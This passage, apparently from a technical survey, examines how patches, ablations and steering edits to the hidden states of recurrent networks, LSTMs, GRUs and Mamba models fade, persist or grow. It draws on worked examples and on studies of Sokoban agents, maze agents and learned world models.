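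With a fixed Jacobian J, some patch will grow if the largest singular value of J is above 1, and none will otherwise. This value is the greatest factor by which J can lengthen any displacement in one step. A non-normal Jacobian doesn't always meet this condition. If the 2 in the corner is lowered below about 0.38, the matrix is still non-normal but no patch ever grows. Bondanelli and Ostojic (2020), in *Coding with transient trajectories in recurrent neural networks*, give the corresponding condition for continuous-time networks. They compared two random networks of 200 units, both stable and non-normal. Every displacement shrank steadily in the network with weaker connections, while some grew before decaying in the other. They also show that an amplified displacement always ends up in a different direction from its original one, as when a patch of y shows up in x, so tracking only the patched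 direction can miss the growth.

How long this can last depends on how close the eigenvectors are to being parallel. *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (2026) studies how networks change during training, but it uses a general bound that also applies here:

‖d(t+k)‖ ≤ κ ρᵏ ‖d(t)‖

Here ρ is the size of the largest eigenvalue and κ is the condition number of the eigenvectors, which is 1 for a normal matrix and increases as the eigenvectors become closer to parallel. In the example κ is about 10, so the bound doesn't guarantee that a patch has shrunk below its original size until step 22. With κ = 1,000 and ρ = 0.99, the guarantee starts at about step 700, several times the length of an ordinary review, so the text can end before a patch decays even if the network is stable.

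Trained recurrent networks tend to be non-normal, as *Task-Parametrized Dynamics* reports across several tasks. Random noise may not reveal this non-normality. In *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) studied puzzle-solving networks in which random displacements shrank steadily even though a few directions were strongly amplified.

Eigenvalues are an even less reliable guide to whether a displacement will shrink when the Jacobian changes from step to step. Suppose two inputs alternate, one with the Jacobian [[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]] and the other with [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]]. Both matrices have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue, so under either input alone every displacement eventually shrinks toward zero. When the inputs alternate, a patch that increases y by 1 produces a displacement of length 4.4 after two steps and 19.6 after four, and it keeps growing.

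Pervez and Locatello attribute much of the error in long simulations to this combination. When they trained simulators with a penalty on non-normal Jacobians and on Jacobians whose order of multiplication matters, the simulators stayed accurate for longer. They also write that the growth can occur even when each Jacobian is contractive. This is true only if "contractive" means that the eigenvalues have magnitude below one, because if no single Jacobian can lengthen any displacement, no product of them can either.

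### The finite-time Lyapunov indicator

A researcher who can run the network twice doesn't need to calculate any Jacobians. The finite-time Lyapunov indicator summarizes how much the distance between the two runs has grown or shrunk after K steps:

λ(K) = (1/K) ln( ‖d(t+K)‖ / ‖d(t)‖ )

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* calculates it from a normal run and a "shadow" run that starts from a minutely altered state. (The paper divides by K − 1 instead of K, which makes almost no difference at its K of 1,000.) A negative value means that the displacement is smaller than it was at the start, a positive value that it is larger, and a value near zero that its size has hardly changed. Halving at every step gives −0.69. The examples so far give these values:

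| Example | Patch (x, y) | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 16 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line attractor | (1, −1) | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Line attractor | (0, 1) | −0.35 | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Stable, non-normal | (0, 1) | 0.72 | 0.37 | −0.005 | −0.09 |
| Alternating inputs | (0, 1) | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The last two rows are identical after one step, although one patch later disappears and the other grows without limit. A positive value therefore means net growth so far, not instability. *Nonequilibrium Phases of Repulsive Self-Attention* (2026) contains a similar case in a mathematical model of attention layers. Every small displacement from the model's stable repeating orbit eventually dies out, but one grew by 6% over the first cycle before it decayed, and the indicator was positive in the meantime.

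*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* treats positive values of the indicator as a mark of chaos and negative ones as the defining signature of a limit cycle, an attractor in the form of a repeating loop. This interpretation calls for some caution. Temporary growth is unlikely to explain a positive value over a horizon of 1,000 steps, but a state that returns to a fixed point also gives a negative value. The indicator also doesn't account for direction. In the second row of the table, it settles at zero because the displacement returns to its original length, even though the displacement has moved from a variable that doesn't affect the output to the one that does.

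### Where the linear account ends

The Jacobian product is exact only in the limit of tiny patches, and real patches are often large. The counter that rounds its count before each update is an extreme case. At almost every count, a tiny change doesn't affect the next count, so the Jacobian is 0 and the linear rule implies that every patch disappears within a step. A patch that adds 0.3 to a count of 3 does disappear, because 3.3 rounds back to 3, but a patch that adds 2 persists, because 5 is also a whole number.

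In trained networks the failure is more gradual. Chen and Liu used Jacobians from the unpatched run to predict how a full-size patch would change the next eight outputs. Across three networks and two kinds of trial, the median error ranged from 19% to 116% of the actual change, where an error over 100% is worse than predicting no change. The errors were larger when the patch altered whether or how the discs collided. For pushes a tenth the size of the patch, Jacobians taken at the state being pushed gave an almost perfect ranking of the effects of 52 directions. Linear predictions were also better for the patch's path through the hidden state than for its full effect on the output. When Chen and Liu replaced the patched state partway through with the one predicted by the Jacobian product and let the network run on normally, the simulation usually kept more than 85% of the patch's benefit.

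A single fixed Jacobian is a cruder approximation than the product of the Jacobians along the run. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran a linearized version of their sentiment network over whole reviews, small errors at each step added up, and the linearized version classified reviews much less accurately than the original.

If the Jacobian changes with every word, there is also no single left eigenvector, so a patch is multiplied instead by the gradient of a later output with respect to the current state. Backpropagation computes this gradient by multiplying the output weights by each Jacobian in turn, starting with the latest. In the line-attractor example, the gradient is (1, 0) for the current output, (1, 0.5) for the next and (1, 0.75) for the one after that, and it approaches the left eigenvector (1, 1). Unlike the eigenvector, the gradient is specific to one sequence and one later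 timestep.

Near a stable fixed point, the Jacobian correctly shows that small displacements shrink, but it doesn't show how far away the next basin begins. In a two-state memory, for instance, a patch that crosses the basin boundary flips the memory instead of fading. In *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, Dabholkar and Barak (2025) locate such boundaries by training a separate neural network to compute a quantity that is zero exactly on the boundary and grows exponentially as the state moves away from it. They then search for the smallest displacement that brings this quantity to zero.

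The shortest push across the boundary between two attractors usually doesn't point at the attractor on the other side. In a three-unit GRU that stored two bits as four stable states, a push toward the nearest part of the boundary switched the memory, while a push of the same size aimed straight at the desired state fell short. In a 64-unit network, the method again found a shorter way across than the straight line to the other attractor. These calculations hold the input constant, but during ordinary processing each new word can move the boundary.

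## Does it matter which part of the state is changed, and for how long?

An experimenter can patch one of an LSTM's two vectors, the hidden vector h or the cell vector c, while leaving the other alone. The LSTM's update is

c(t+1) = f ⊙ c(t) + i ⊙ g

h(t+1) = o ⊙ tanh(c(t+1))

where ⊙ means unit-by-unit multiplication. The network computes g, f, i and o from h(t) and the next input. The candidate g is new content for the cell. The forget gate f sets how much of the old cell value stays, the input gate i how much of the candidate goes in, and the output gate o how much of the result appears in h.

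Because the gates lie between 0 and 1, each entry of h has the same sign as the matching entry of c and is never larger in magnitude. Copying only h from a run where an entry is positive into a run where it is negative therefore creates a pair of h and c that no input can produce. In some variants the output gate can be negative, and then only the limit on magnitude holds. The mismatch disappears after one step, because the network computes the next h from the next c. How much of the patch's effect remains depends on how strongly the old h and the old c each influence the next c.

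When only h or only c is patched, the cell state c usually determines which memory the network keeps. For example, a single LSTM unit with f = 0.9, i = 0.2, o close to 1 and g = tanh(3h) has two stable memories, one with c near 1.99 and h near 0.96, and the other with both signs reversed. Suppose the target run stores the positive memory and the source run stores the negative one. If we patch only h, the next cell value is 0.9 × 1.99 − 0.2 × 0.99 = 1.59, and the unit returns to the positive memory. If we patch only c, the next cell value is −1.59, and the unit switches to the negative memory.

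A patch to the hidden vector can overwrite the cell's old memory if it changes the gates. Suppose the patched h, together with the next input, moves f to 0.1 and i to 1. The next cell value is then 0.1 × 1.99 − 0.99, or about −0.8. The network's own update has erased the old memory, and once the gates return to their usual values, the state continues to −1.99.

An LSTM's output depends on h, so a patch to h changes the output immediately but may then vanish, while a patch to c changes it one step later and may last. The immediate output is therefore a misleading guide to a patch's lasting effect, as with the two-variable line attractor. Joining h and c before patching, as Grant and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

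### Gates computed from a patched state

A GRU has only one vector, but that vector both stores content and controls the gates. Its update is

h(t+1) = (1 − z) ⊙ h(t) + z ⊙ n

where the update gate z is the fraction of each old value that the network replaces and n is the candidate that replaces it. The network computes both from h(t) and the next input, so a patch can change them. For a small displacement d of a single unit,

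d(t+1) ≈ [(1 − z) + z ∂n/∂h + (n − h) ∂z/∂h] d(t)

The term 1 − z is the fraction of the displacement that the unit keeps. The term with ∂n/∂h is what the network writes back because it computed the candidate from the patched value, and the term with ∂z/∂h comes from the change in the gate. If only the 1 − z term matters, 67% of the displacement is left after 20 steps when z is 0.02, and almost none is left when z is 0.5.

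Patching more of the source state can have a less lasting effect, even when the patch writes the same number into the memory unit, because it can also change that unit's gate. Suppose the gate is z = σ(8p − 4), where σ is the logistic function and p is another unit that is 0 when the network should hold its memory and 1 when it should overwrite it. If we patch only the memory unit and leave p at 0, z is 0.018 and 98% of the patched value remains after the next step. If we also copy p = 1 from the source run, z is 0.982 and only 2% remains.

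GRU units normally stay between −1 and 1, because each new value is a weighted average of the old value and a candidate in that range. Values from another run are also within this range, but adding a vector to the state can push a unit to, say, 1.6. The excess can then only shrink, at a rate that depends on the update gate z. With z at 0.018, it may take about 38 steps to halve, so the unit can remain outside its normal range for much of a sentence.

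### Fading without correction in state-space models

If the patched and unpatched runs of a Mamba layer receive the same inputs, the input terms in its linear update (B times the input) cancel, and only the matrix A acts on the displacement:

d(t+1) = A(t+1) d(t)

A coordinate with a decay factor of 0.9 keeps 12% of its displacement after 20 steps, and one with a factor of 0.99 keeps 82%. This calculation is exact for displacements of any size, unlike the Jacobian product.

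It also means that the layer processes natural and unnatural values in the same way. Unlike the rounding counter, which removed a small fractional displacement but kept a whole-number one, a linear state shrinks both by the same percentage, along with the memory it is supposed to hold. The patched run would converge just as readily on an unpatched run whose state was wrong, so a shrinking displacement on a plot against time does not show that the state was repaired, though it can look like repair.

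The condition that inputs stay the same holds for a patched layer while the model reads a fixed text. A patch to layer 20, for example, doesn't affect layers 1 to 19, so layer 20's inputs don't change and its displacement fades exactly as the rule predicts. Any correction must come from outside layer 20. The layers above receive altered inputs, which also alter their A and B, and they may offset the patch's effect on the prediction. Once the model generates its own text, its output goes back into layer 1, and the condition no longer holds.

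Repeated edits build up in a hidden state that decays by a constant factor at each token. If an experimenter adds the same vector at every token, the displacement after 20 tokens is 8.8 times that vector with a decay factor of 0.9 and 18 times with a factor of 0.99. As more tokens are processed, the displacement approaches 10 and 100 times the vector, respectively.

This matters for the edits by Wang and Reid, which they applied at every position of the prompt. In one test, they tried to make a Mamba model name one country, such as Brazil, when it was about to name another, such as Canada. An edit succeeded if the target word was among the model's five most likely next words. They could edit the recurrent state, the residual stream (the vector that passes from layer to layer for the current token), or both. On Mamba-2, a new editing rule raised the success of joint edits from 114 of 335 trials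 to 333 of 335. The rise did not come from adding a second site, because both figures are for joint edits.

The old rule exchanged the state's coordinates along two directions, a for the source concept and b for the target. The new rule, sign-guarded steering, is

s′ = s + |s · a| (b − a)

where a and b have length 1. The absolute value ensures that the edit always pushes from the source toward the target.

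Exchanging two coordinates twice restores their original values, so if the state carries the exchanged values to the next token with little decay, the next exchange largely undoes the last one. This may be one reason exchange in the recurrent state alone succeeded on only 1 of Mamba-2's 335 trials, compared with 258 for the new rule. Repeated edits under the new rule can instead accumulate. If a and b are perpendicular and s · a is negative, each edit doubles the component along a. With a decay factor of 0.9, that component grows by 80% per token until new input reverses its sign.

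The size of the edits mattered. When Wang and Reid capped the size of each state edit on Mamba-2 at a small fixed value, successes fell from 258 to 49. Edits of matching size in random directions produced no successes, so the direction mattered too.

We have to keep the rule the same to see what a second site adds. The two-hop task in the table requires the model to use the edited concept. If the edit replaces Brazil with Mexico as an unstated intermediate step, the model's answer about the country's language should change from Portuguese to Spanish.

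| Model and task | Rule | Residual stream only | Recurrent state only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2, naming the target | Sign-guarded | 291 of 335 | 258 of 335 | 333 of 335 |
| Mamba-3, naming the target | Sign-guarded | 713 of 728 | 662 of 728 | 677 of 728 |
| Mamba-3, two-hop answer | Sign-guarded | 0 of 90 | 16 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Mamba-3, two-hop answer | Same rule without the absolute value | 3 of 90 | 12 of 90 | 14 of 90 |

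Adding the second site helped on Mamba-2. On Mamba-3, it lowered naming success below that of the residual edit alone and eliminated the 16 correct two-hop answers. Wang and Reid say the joint edit disrupted the state edit. But the residual edit alone scored 0 on two-hop answers, so it may have overridden the state edit's effect. The last row is also evidence against a general conflict between the sites, since the joint edit did slightly better there than either edit alone.

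Another possible explanation is that the push is too large. Under the sign-guarded rule, models often output the edited concept itself instead of the requested answer about it, such as "Newton" instead of his first name. In one Mamba-1 trial, the residual edit alone made Brazil the most likely next word and the state edit alone made it the second most likely, but with both edits together it ranked 11,560th.

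### One timestep or many

The effects of an intervention's value and duration are easiest to see in a one-unit memory with the update x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t)). This memory has stable fixed points near +0.96 and −0.96, and an unstable fixed point at 0 that separates their basins of attraction.

Zero ablation of a stored +0.96 puts the memory exactly on this boundary. Without input it stays there, and an experimenter might conclude that the memory is gone. But near 0, each step roughly doubles a small push. A nudge of 0.01 grows to 0.16 in four steps and 0.95 in nine, while a nudge of −0.01 leads to −0.95. The network ends up with a full-strength memory whose sign depends on a tiny input that arrived after the ablation.

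Mean ablation does the same if half of all runs store each value, because the mean is then 0. If 70% of runs store +0.96, the mean is +0.38, which is in the positive basin and grows to 0.95 within four steps. Mean ablation then has no lasting effect on 70% of the runs and flips the stored value in the rest. Resampling writes +0.96 or −0.96, which are both values the memory normally takes. With the same 70:30 split, it flips 42% of the runs on average. After any of the three methods, the network soon holds a memory again.

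Clamping this single unit would mainly postpone the outcome. Duration matters more when other parts of the state hold the same information. Suppose the network keeps three copies of the memory and updates each one to tanh(2m), where m is the average of the three. All three store +0.96, and we overwrite one with −0.96. After a single patch, the average is still +0.32 and all three copies return to +0.96. If we hold the altered copy at −0.96, the other two fall to 0.56 after one step and 0.11 after two. The memory still recovers if we release the altered copy after two timesteps, but after three the average is −0.24 and all three copies go to −0.96.

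The table shows where a memory of +0.96 ends up, without further input:

| Value written | Only copy, once | One of three copies, once | One of three copies, for three timesteps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero, or the mean of a 50:50 split) | 0, until an input tips it | +0.96 | +0.96 |
| +0.38 (the mean of a 70:30 split) | +0.96 | +0.96 | +0.96 |
| −0.96 (from a run with the other memory) | −0.96 | +0.96 | −0.96 |

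Briefly patching a unit that carries the memory can therefore fail, because the other copies of the memory restore the unit's original value. Clamping the unit can work because it holds the new value long enough for the other copies to change to match.

When resampling a unit over many timesteps, an experimenter can replay its whole time course from another run or draw a new value at each step. With new draws, each value is natural, but the unit jumps between +0.96 and −0.96 in a way that it never does in a run. A streak of negative draws could carry the other two copies across the boundary.

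The effect of an ablation that lasts the whole run may come from only a few timesteps. In *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, Krause, Cook and colleagues trained 100-unit networks to add up one of two noisy signals, depending on a context cue. They then rebuilt one network's recurrent weights from only their largest components. With 60 components, the state reached the correct endpoint in both conditions they examined, but with 61 it reached the same endpoint in both, which was wrong for one. The dynamics of the two versions differed substantially only in the region the state passes through at the start of a trial, and the later dynamics didn't correct the error.

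Adding a component of the original weights thus made the network worse, so the effect of removing a component can depend on which others remain. Krause and colleagues instead ranked directions in the weights by how much removing each one changed the next state, measured at states that the network visits. About 15 directions were enough to reach the original performance, whereas the example network had needed 88 of its largest components. When they measured the changes at random states, the same number of directions performed much worse.

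Permanent changes can also improve performance. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) multiplied selected activations by 2 or 5 throughout inference, and scores rose by 8.27% on average across seven state-space models and six benchmarks. They selected the activations partly by zeroing them and measuring how much next-word prediction worsened. Multiplying activations by 5 probably takes them outside their usual range, so good performance doesn't show that an intervention has kept the network near the states it normally visits.

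### Silencing and doubling "kick neurons"

The 60-step clamp in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* is a good example of a sustained intervention with controls. A hidden Markov model is a process that switches at random between a few hidden states, each with its own output probabilities. The paper describes networks trained to imitate such processes while receiving random noise as input. A trained network's state settles at a single fixed point without noise, but with noise it circles between slow regions, called clusters, that correspond to different outputs.

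In a network that imitated a two-state process, two groups of three neurons appeared to start the transitions, one group for each direction. Strongly negative input keeps these "kick neurons" silent while the state is in the cluster they lead out of. As the state nears the edge of the cluster, their input approaches zero, and a little more noise is enough to activate them.

The researchers multiplied the activity of the kick neurons by a factor μ and compared runs with the same starting states and the same noise. With μ = 0, the state stayed trapped in its cluster. With μ = 2, it left but overshot the other cluster. Removing the noise-driven input that the kick neurons receive from a larger population also trapped the state, and doubling that input also made it overshoot. When the researchers manipulated neurons outside that population instead, the network kept switching, so disturbing the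 network does not by itself cause trapping.

Multiplying a neuron's activity by μ at every step also multiplies its row of the Jacobian by μ. This changes the network's dynamics for as long as the intervention lasts, whereas a patch only moves the state within the existing dynamics. Silencing the kick neurons removed the paper's "critical pairs" of eigenvalues, which is consistent with the state settling at a fixed point instead of circling. Doubling their activity left the number of critical pairs unchanged, and the state kept circling.

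Silencing is a more convincing intervention than doubling. The kick neurons are already at zero in the cluster they move the state out of, so clamping them to zero doesn't displace the state until they would have become active. The state then stays in a region it normally visits, though for unusually long. Doubling sends the state past the other cluster, where its behavior may be less informative about ordinary switching. Mean ablation would have been a poor substitute for zeroing because it would give the kick neurons constant positive activity even in the cluster where they are normally silent, which might itself trigger the transition the experimenter wanted to prevent.

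### Repeated edits in agents that play Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Several groups have studied recurrent agents whose LSTM layers hold a small vector for each square of the board and update it three times per move. These vectors encode where the agent expects to walk and push boxes.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) built levels with a short and a long route and tried to make the agent take the long one. They edited only the cell vectors. At squares on the short route, they added a vector meaning "never" at every move. At the start of the long route, they added a vector for the desired direction, but only until the agent had stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. When they steered the agent's path, the agent solved the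 level by the long route in 90 to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they edited. When they steered a box, the rate was 56 to 81%.

The "never" edit is repeated, probably because the agent keeps replanning. The board still shows the short route, so the network can rebuild its original plan from the next observation. The directional edit has to stop because it describes the next time something happens at that square. If it stayed in place after the agent passed, it would encode a second visit the agent doesn't need to make.

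Repeating an edit also repeats any damage it does. Random vectors of similar length diverted the agent's own path in roughly 30% of cases, though this rate varied widely between vectors. Some of the successes may therefore come from disturbing the state in general, although the trained vectors did far better.

More direct evidence of replanning comes from Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They edited both the hidden and the cell vectors, usually at only one square at a time. When they stopped imposing a worse plan, the agent in most cases formed a better one and followed it. They suggest that the edited network may malfunction because the other squares still hold contradictory information, much like the two unaltered copies in the three-copy memory. Very strong edits made the agent act at random, so simply increasing the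 strength was not a reliable fix.

An experimenter can also remove a unit's memory without holding the unit at a fixed value. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) set the previous value of selected channels to zero and let the network recompute their current value. (A channel is one entry of the vectors, taken across all squares.) Each channel could still respond to the board and to other channels, but it could no longer maintain a plan by itself. This kept its activity closer to what the network encounters in training than clamping it at zero would. Zeroing the previous values of the 59 channels they had identified as storing plans reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing the same to 37 randomly chosen plan channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels explains only a small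 part of the difference.

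## Do trained networks repair, carry or amplify a patch?

The Sokoban agents often replaced an imposed plan with a better one, but they saw the board again at every move. When a displacement disappears in such an agent, the recurrent weights may have pulled the state back, or new observations may have overwritten it. Much of the evidence that trained networks repair a patch comes from agents that keep receiving observations, so it is consistent with both explanations.

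### Agents that return to their loop

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* describes experiments with agents in mazes and in Procgen, a set of arcade games with randomly generated levels. In the maze, a GRU agent moves on a 10-by-10 grid and sees only the 3-by-3 area around it. When it reaches the goal, it goes back to the start but keeps its hidden state, so it can use what it learned about the maze. After several rounds, it repeats one route, and its hidden state follows the same loop each time.

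The researchers then added random noise to the hidden state at a single step. In the mazes and many of the games, the state left the loop briefly and came back. The plots of these returns show only the main directions of variation of the undisturbed run, so they might not show a displacement in another direction. The Lyapunov indicator avoids this problem because it uses the full distance between the two runs. Over 1,000 steps, it was negative for trained GRU agents in the mazes and for trained GRU and Mamba agents in Jumper, one of the games, and positive for untrained networks with random weights. The paper also shows loops in plain recurrent networks, but it reports Lyapunov indicators only for GRUs and Mamba.

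In the games Bossfight and Bigfish, the state wandered for much longer and partly settled again only in some levels. The paper attributes this to moving enemies and prey, which keep the agent's observations from repeating. If that is right, repeating observations help bring the state back in the other games.

The contrast with untrained networks is less informative than it looks because the indicator covers the agent and its environment together, so one changed move can make it positive. For example, if a displacement of one millionth changes a move and the two agents end up about 1 unit apart, the indicator after 1,000 steps is ln(10⁶)/1000, or about 0.014, even if the hidden state itself amplifies nothing. In untrained Mamba agents, the divergence almost has to come from changed observations, since a displacement of a Mamba state fades as long as the inputs stay the same.

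### Weights or fresh observations?

Two one-unit memories illustrate why the causes are hard to tell apart. One unit copies what it sees, with the update h(t+1) = 0.5h(t) + 0.5x(t+1), where x is 1 while a landmark is in view and 0 otherwise. The other is the two-state memory from the previous section, h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t)), which ignores its input. We subtract 0.4 from each and wait three steps:

| Unit | Input | Unpatched value | Patched value | Displacement |
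|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying unit | Landmark in view | 1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Copying unit | Blank | 0.125 | 0.075 | −0.05 |
| Two-state memory | Blank | 0.96 | 0.95 | −0.01 |

The copying unit returns to 1 only because the landmark is still there. With a blank input, its displacement shrinks just as fast, but the memory shrinks at the same rate, as in a Mamba layer. A second comparison, between two unpatched runs that start with different memories, distinguishes repair from forgetting. If the network is repairing the patch rather than forgetting, these runs stay apart.

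*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* reports the eigenvalues of the Jacobian of f(h) − h, where f is the recurrent update with the inputs left out, at 50 states along the loop of a GRU maze agent. All of them had negative real parts, and the paper concludes that nearby states move closer together all along the loop. Negative real parts don't guarantee this in a network that updates in discrete steps. If the update itself has an eigenvalue of −1.5, the corresponding eigenvalue of f(h) − h is −2.5, which is negative, yet a displacement in that direction flips its sign and grows by half at every step. Even if every eigenvalue of the update were small, a product of different Jacobians could still enlarge a displacement, as happened with the alternating inputs in an earlier section.

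In a replay experiment in the same paper, the researchers recorded the observations of a settled agent over one round of its route. They started the network from 100,000 random hidden states and fed it the recording repeatedly for 1,000 steps, regardless of the actions it chose. Many of these states settled into a repeating loop, but most of the loops produced the wrong actions. Only a few tight clusters produced actions that matched the recording.

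Correct observations therefore don't restore the correct state from every starting point. With the same inputs and weights, the network can settle into different loops depending on where it started. Noise fades if it leaves the state in the basin of the correct loop, but a larger patch may move the state out of that basin and into another loop for as long as the recording continues. In a live maze, the wrong actions would soon change what the agent sees, which could push the state out of the wrong loop.

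The paper's theory also gives the observations a large role. It assumes there is a region of states in which the update brings any two states closer together under every input, and proves that a repeating input then leads to exactly one repeating loop. Applying the same proof to a constant input gives a single fixed point rather than a loop. Under this assumption, the weights make states converge, but the changing observations determine what they converge to.

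An experimenter could separate the two causes by applying the same patch in three settings: with live observations, with a recording of what the unpatched agent saw, and with blank observations for both runs. If the state returns only with live observations, that would mean the agent's own actions help to correct it. If it also returns with the recording but not with blanks, the observations bring it back. If the displacement fades with blanks while the states for two different mazes remain distinct, the weights can correct the state by themselves. The noise experiment doesn't show which cause is responsible, because the paper describes the observation stream only as "otherwise unchanged", which could mean either live or recorded observations.

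Copying in the agent's own state from five steps later on the same loop would also help. This patch uses only a visited state and disturbs only the timing. If the network falls back into step with the recording, the observations determine its timing, and if it stays five steps ahead, the recurrent dynamics do.

### Inserting a remembered route

In the experiment that cut the maze agent's typical settling time from 250 steps to 50, the researchers also tested which part of the hidden state holds the route. They used canonical correlation analysis to find the directions in the state that correlate most strongly with features of the agent's path. They then took a state from a settled loop, randomized some of these directions, and inserted the result at the start of an episode.

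| Hidden state at the start | Most common time to settle |
|---|---|
| Empty memory | About 250 steps |
| State from a settled loop | About 50 steps |
| Same state, path-related directions kept, the rest random | About 50 steps |
| Same state, path-related directions random, the rest kept | About 250 steps |

The path-related directions are clearly enough to give the agent its head start. The paper also calls the remaining directions causally irrelevant for the task, but that doesn't follow. Random values in those directions may do no harm because the network doesn't use them, or because it corrects them within a few steps. Redrawing the values at every step would distinguish the two explanations, since the network would have no time to correct them.

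In the last row, where the path-related directions held random values, the most common time was about the same as with an empty memory. The random values could have encoded a wrong route, and following it might have taken longer than starting with no memory, so the agent apparently dropped the false information and explored again. The researchers ran this test only on GRU agents in mazes, so the result may not apply to the games in which the state was slow to settle.

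### A velocity change carried for twelve steps

If a network receives no observations after the patch, later observations can't explain what happens to the patched state. Liu and Chen (2026) used this approach with the disc-collision networks described earlier, in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, a different paper from the one on planted pathways. Each network sees the positions and velocities of two discs for five steps, receives no observations for two steps, and sees the discs once more at step 7. It then predicts the next 12 steps without further input.

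A single patch to the 192-dimensional state, right after step 7, was meant to make one disc move as though one component of its velocity had been different. The patch combined four fixed directions, in amounts calculated from the discs' current state and the requested change. Versions with only one or two directions failed.

They first made the same change through the input, by editing the observation the network received at step 7. They needed this native counterfactual to work because a failed patch would be uninformative in a network that could not predict the altered motion. In three newly trained networks, at least 92% of trials passed in every version of this check.

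A patched trial passed if five kinds of error, including errors in the edited velocity and in the next 12 predicted states, all stayed within fixed limits. A network passed if at least 80% of trials passed in each of two groups and it met several other conditions. In one group the discs never touched, and in the other they collided in the unpatched run. Liu and Chen fixed the whole procedure, including the requirement that two of the three new networks pass, before looking at those networks.

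| New network | Discs never touch | Discs collide without the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| 2 | 100% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% |

The third network failed in the group that looks easier, but the two columns aren't directly comparable because the limit on the error in predicted states is almost twice as high for collisions. The rule is also lenient, since a procedure that worked in half of all networks would satisfy it half the time.

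The controls make the result more convincing than the pass rates alone. Random pushes of the same length passed in none of the three networks, and patches meant for the other disc or another timestep failed to produce the intended result. The patch worked at steps 5 to 9, even when Liu and Chen reused the directions and calculation from step 7 unchanged. They had fitted the patch only to changes in one velocity component, but it could change both components of a disc's velocity at once. About 90% of these trials passed, compared with 97% when the network saw the change in its input.

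Half of the training sequences contained a sudden velocity change like the one in the tests, so the patch imitates states that the network had learned to continue from. Liu and Chen also trained networks on undisturbed motion alone, but they didn't try the low-rank patch on those. The experiment therefore shows that a network can carry a patch that lands near familiar states, but it doesn't show what the network would do with a patch that lands in an unfamiliar state.

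### Why the position edits failed

Liu and Chen tried to shift one disc by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 units. The patched runs passed the basic test in all three networks they used for development, but so did runs with no patch and runs with a random push of the same length, so passing was not evidence that the patch had worked. None of the networks met the stricter requirement that the intended patch do better than these alternatives and than a patch for the wrong disc.

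The published error limits may explain this. In the group without collisions, they allow the edited quantity to be wrong by up to 0.39 times its typical spread, while even the largest position shift is at most 0.36 times that spread. If the position test used the same limits, a network that ignored the shift would still be accurate enough to pass.

The smaller velocity changes have the same weakness, because an unpatched run is within the limit for two of the three sizes and exceeds it only for the largest, 0.264. A velocity error does become easier to detect over time, because it keeps moving the disc further off course. After 12 steps of 0.25 time units each, a velocity error of 0.264 becomes a position error of about 0.8, while a position error of 0.20 is still 0.20 if nothing collides. A pass rate therefore means little without the pass rate for unpatched runs, particularly when the requested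 change is small.

### What the patch becomes on the way

Chen and Liu found that the displacement left the patch's four original directions almost at once. In at least one network, those directions then held less of the displacement than the roughly 2% expected by chance for any four directions out of 192. The directions that the Jacobian product had carried forward still held 87 to 97% of it.

The 87 to 97% share mainly measures how close to linear the network is along this path. The patch consists entirely of the four starting directions, so in an exactly linear network the transported directions would contain 100% of the displacement at every later step, whatever the patch encoded. A meaningless patch of the same size might well score about the same.

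Chen and Liu's restarts from the state predicted by the Jacobian product are a harder test because they measure the network's later predictions. The researchers calculated how much of the original patch's reduction in error each restart kept. For example, if the error relative to the native counterfactual is 0.50 without a patch, 0.10 with the patch and 0.14 after the restart, the restart has kept 0.36 of a possible 0.40, or 90%.

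They tested nine networks, with and without collisions, and the median share of the benefit kept ranged from 74 to 103%. A value above 100% means that the restarted run was closer to the native counterfactual than the patched run was. As controls, they also tried restarts based on a patch with its sign reversed, a patch for the wrong disc, and a patch in an unrelated combination of the four directions. Of the original ten networks, seven met every requirement and one had already failed a basic accuracy check. The other two kept most of the benefit but failed other requirements, including some of the comparisons with the controls.

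Chen and Liu got similar results with an LSTM, whose two vectors they joined into a hidden state of 384 numbers. The restarts kept 89 to 99% of the benefit in three networks. The LSTM version needed six directions, since one, two and four had failed in development. It was also an easier test, because Chen and Liu took the patch from the hidden state of the native counterfactual, whereas for the GRU-based networks they calculated it from the requested edit. The LSTM result shows that the network carries a suitable patch forward, but not that an experimenter could construct one without already having the target state.

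Chen and Liu also tested whether a patched network responds to further pushes as it does in the native counterfactual. For each state, they found the directions in which a small push would most change the next eight predictions, then scored the overlap between these sets of directions from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). In two networks, the patch increased the overlap with the native counterfactual by 0.08 to 0.10. In a third, the increase was less than 0.01, and without collisions only 53% of trials moved toward the native counterfactual. A patch can thus redirect a network's predictions without making it respond to later pushes as the native run does.

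### When amplification is part of the task

As described earlier, linear predictions for full-size patches had larger errors when collisions were involved. These errors alone don't show that the displacement grew, because the true change can also be smaller than predicted. But a network ought to amplify some differences when there are collisions.

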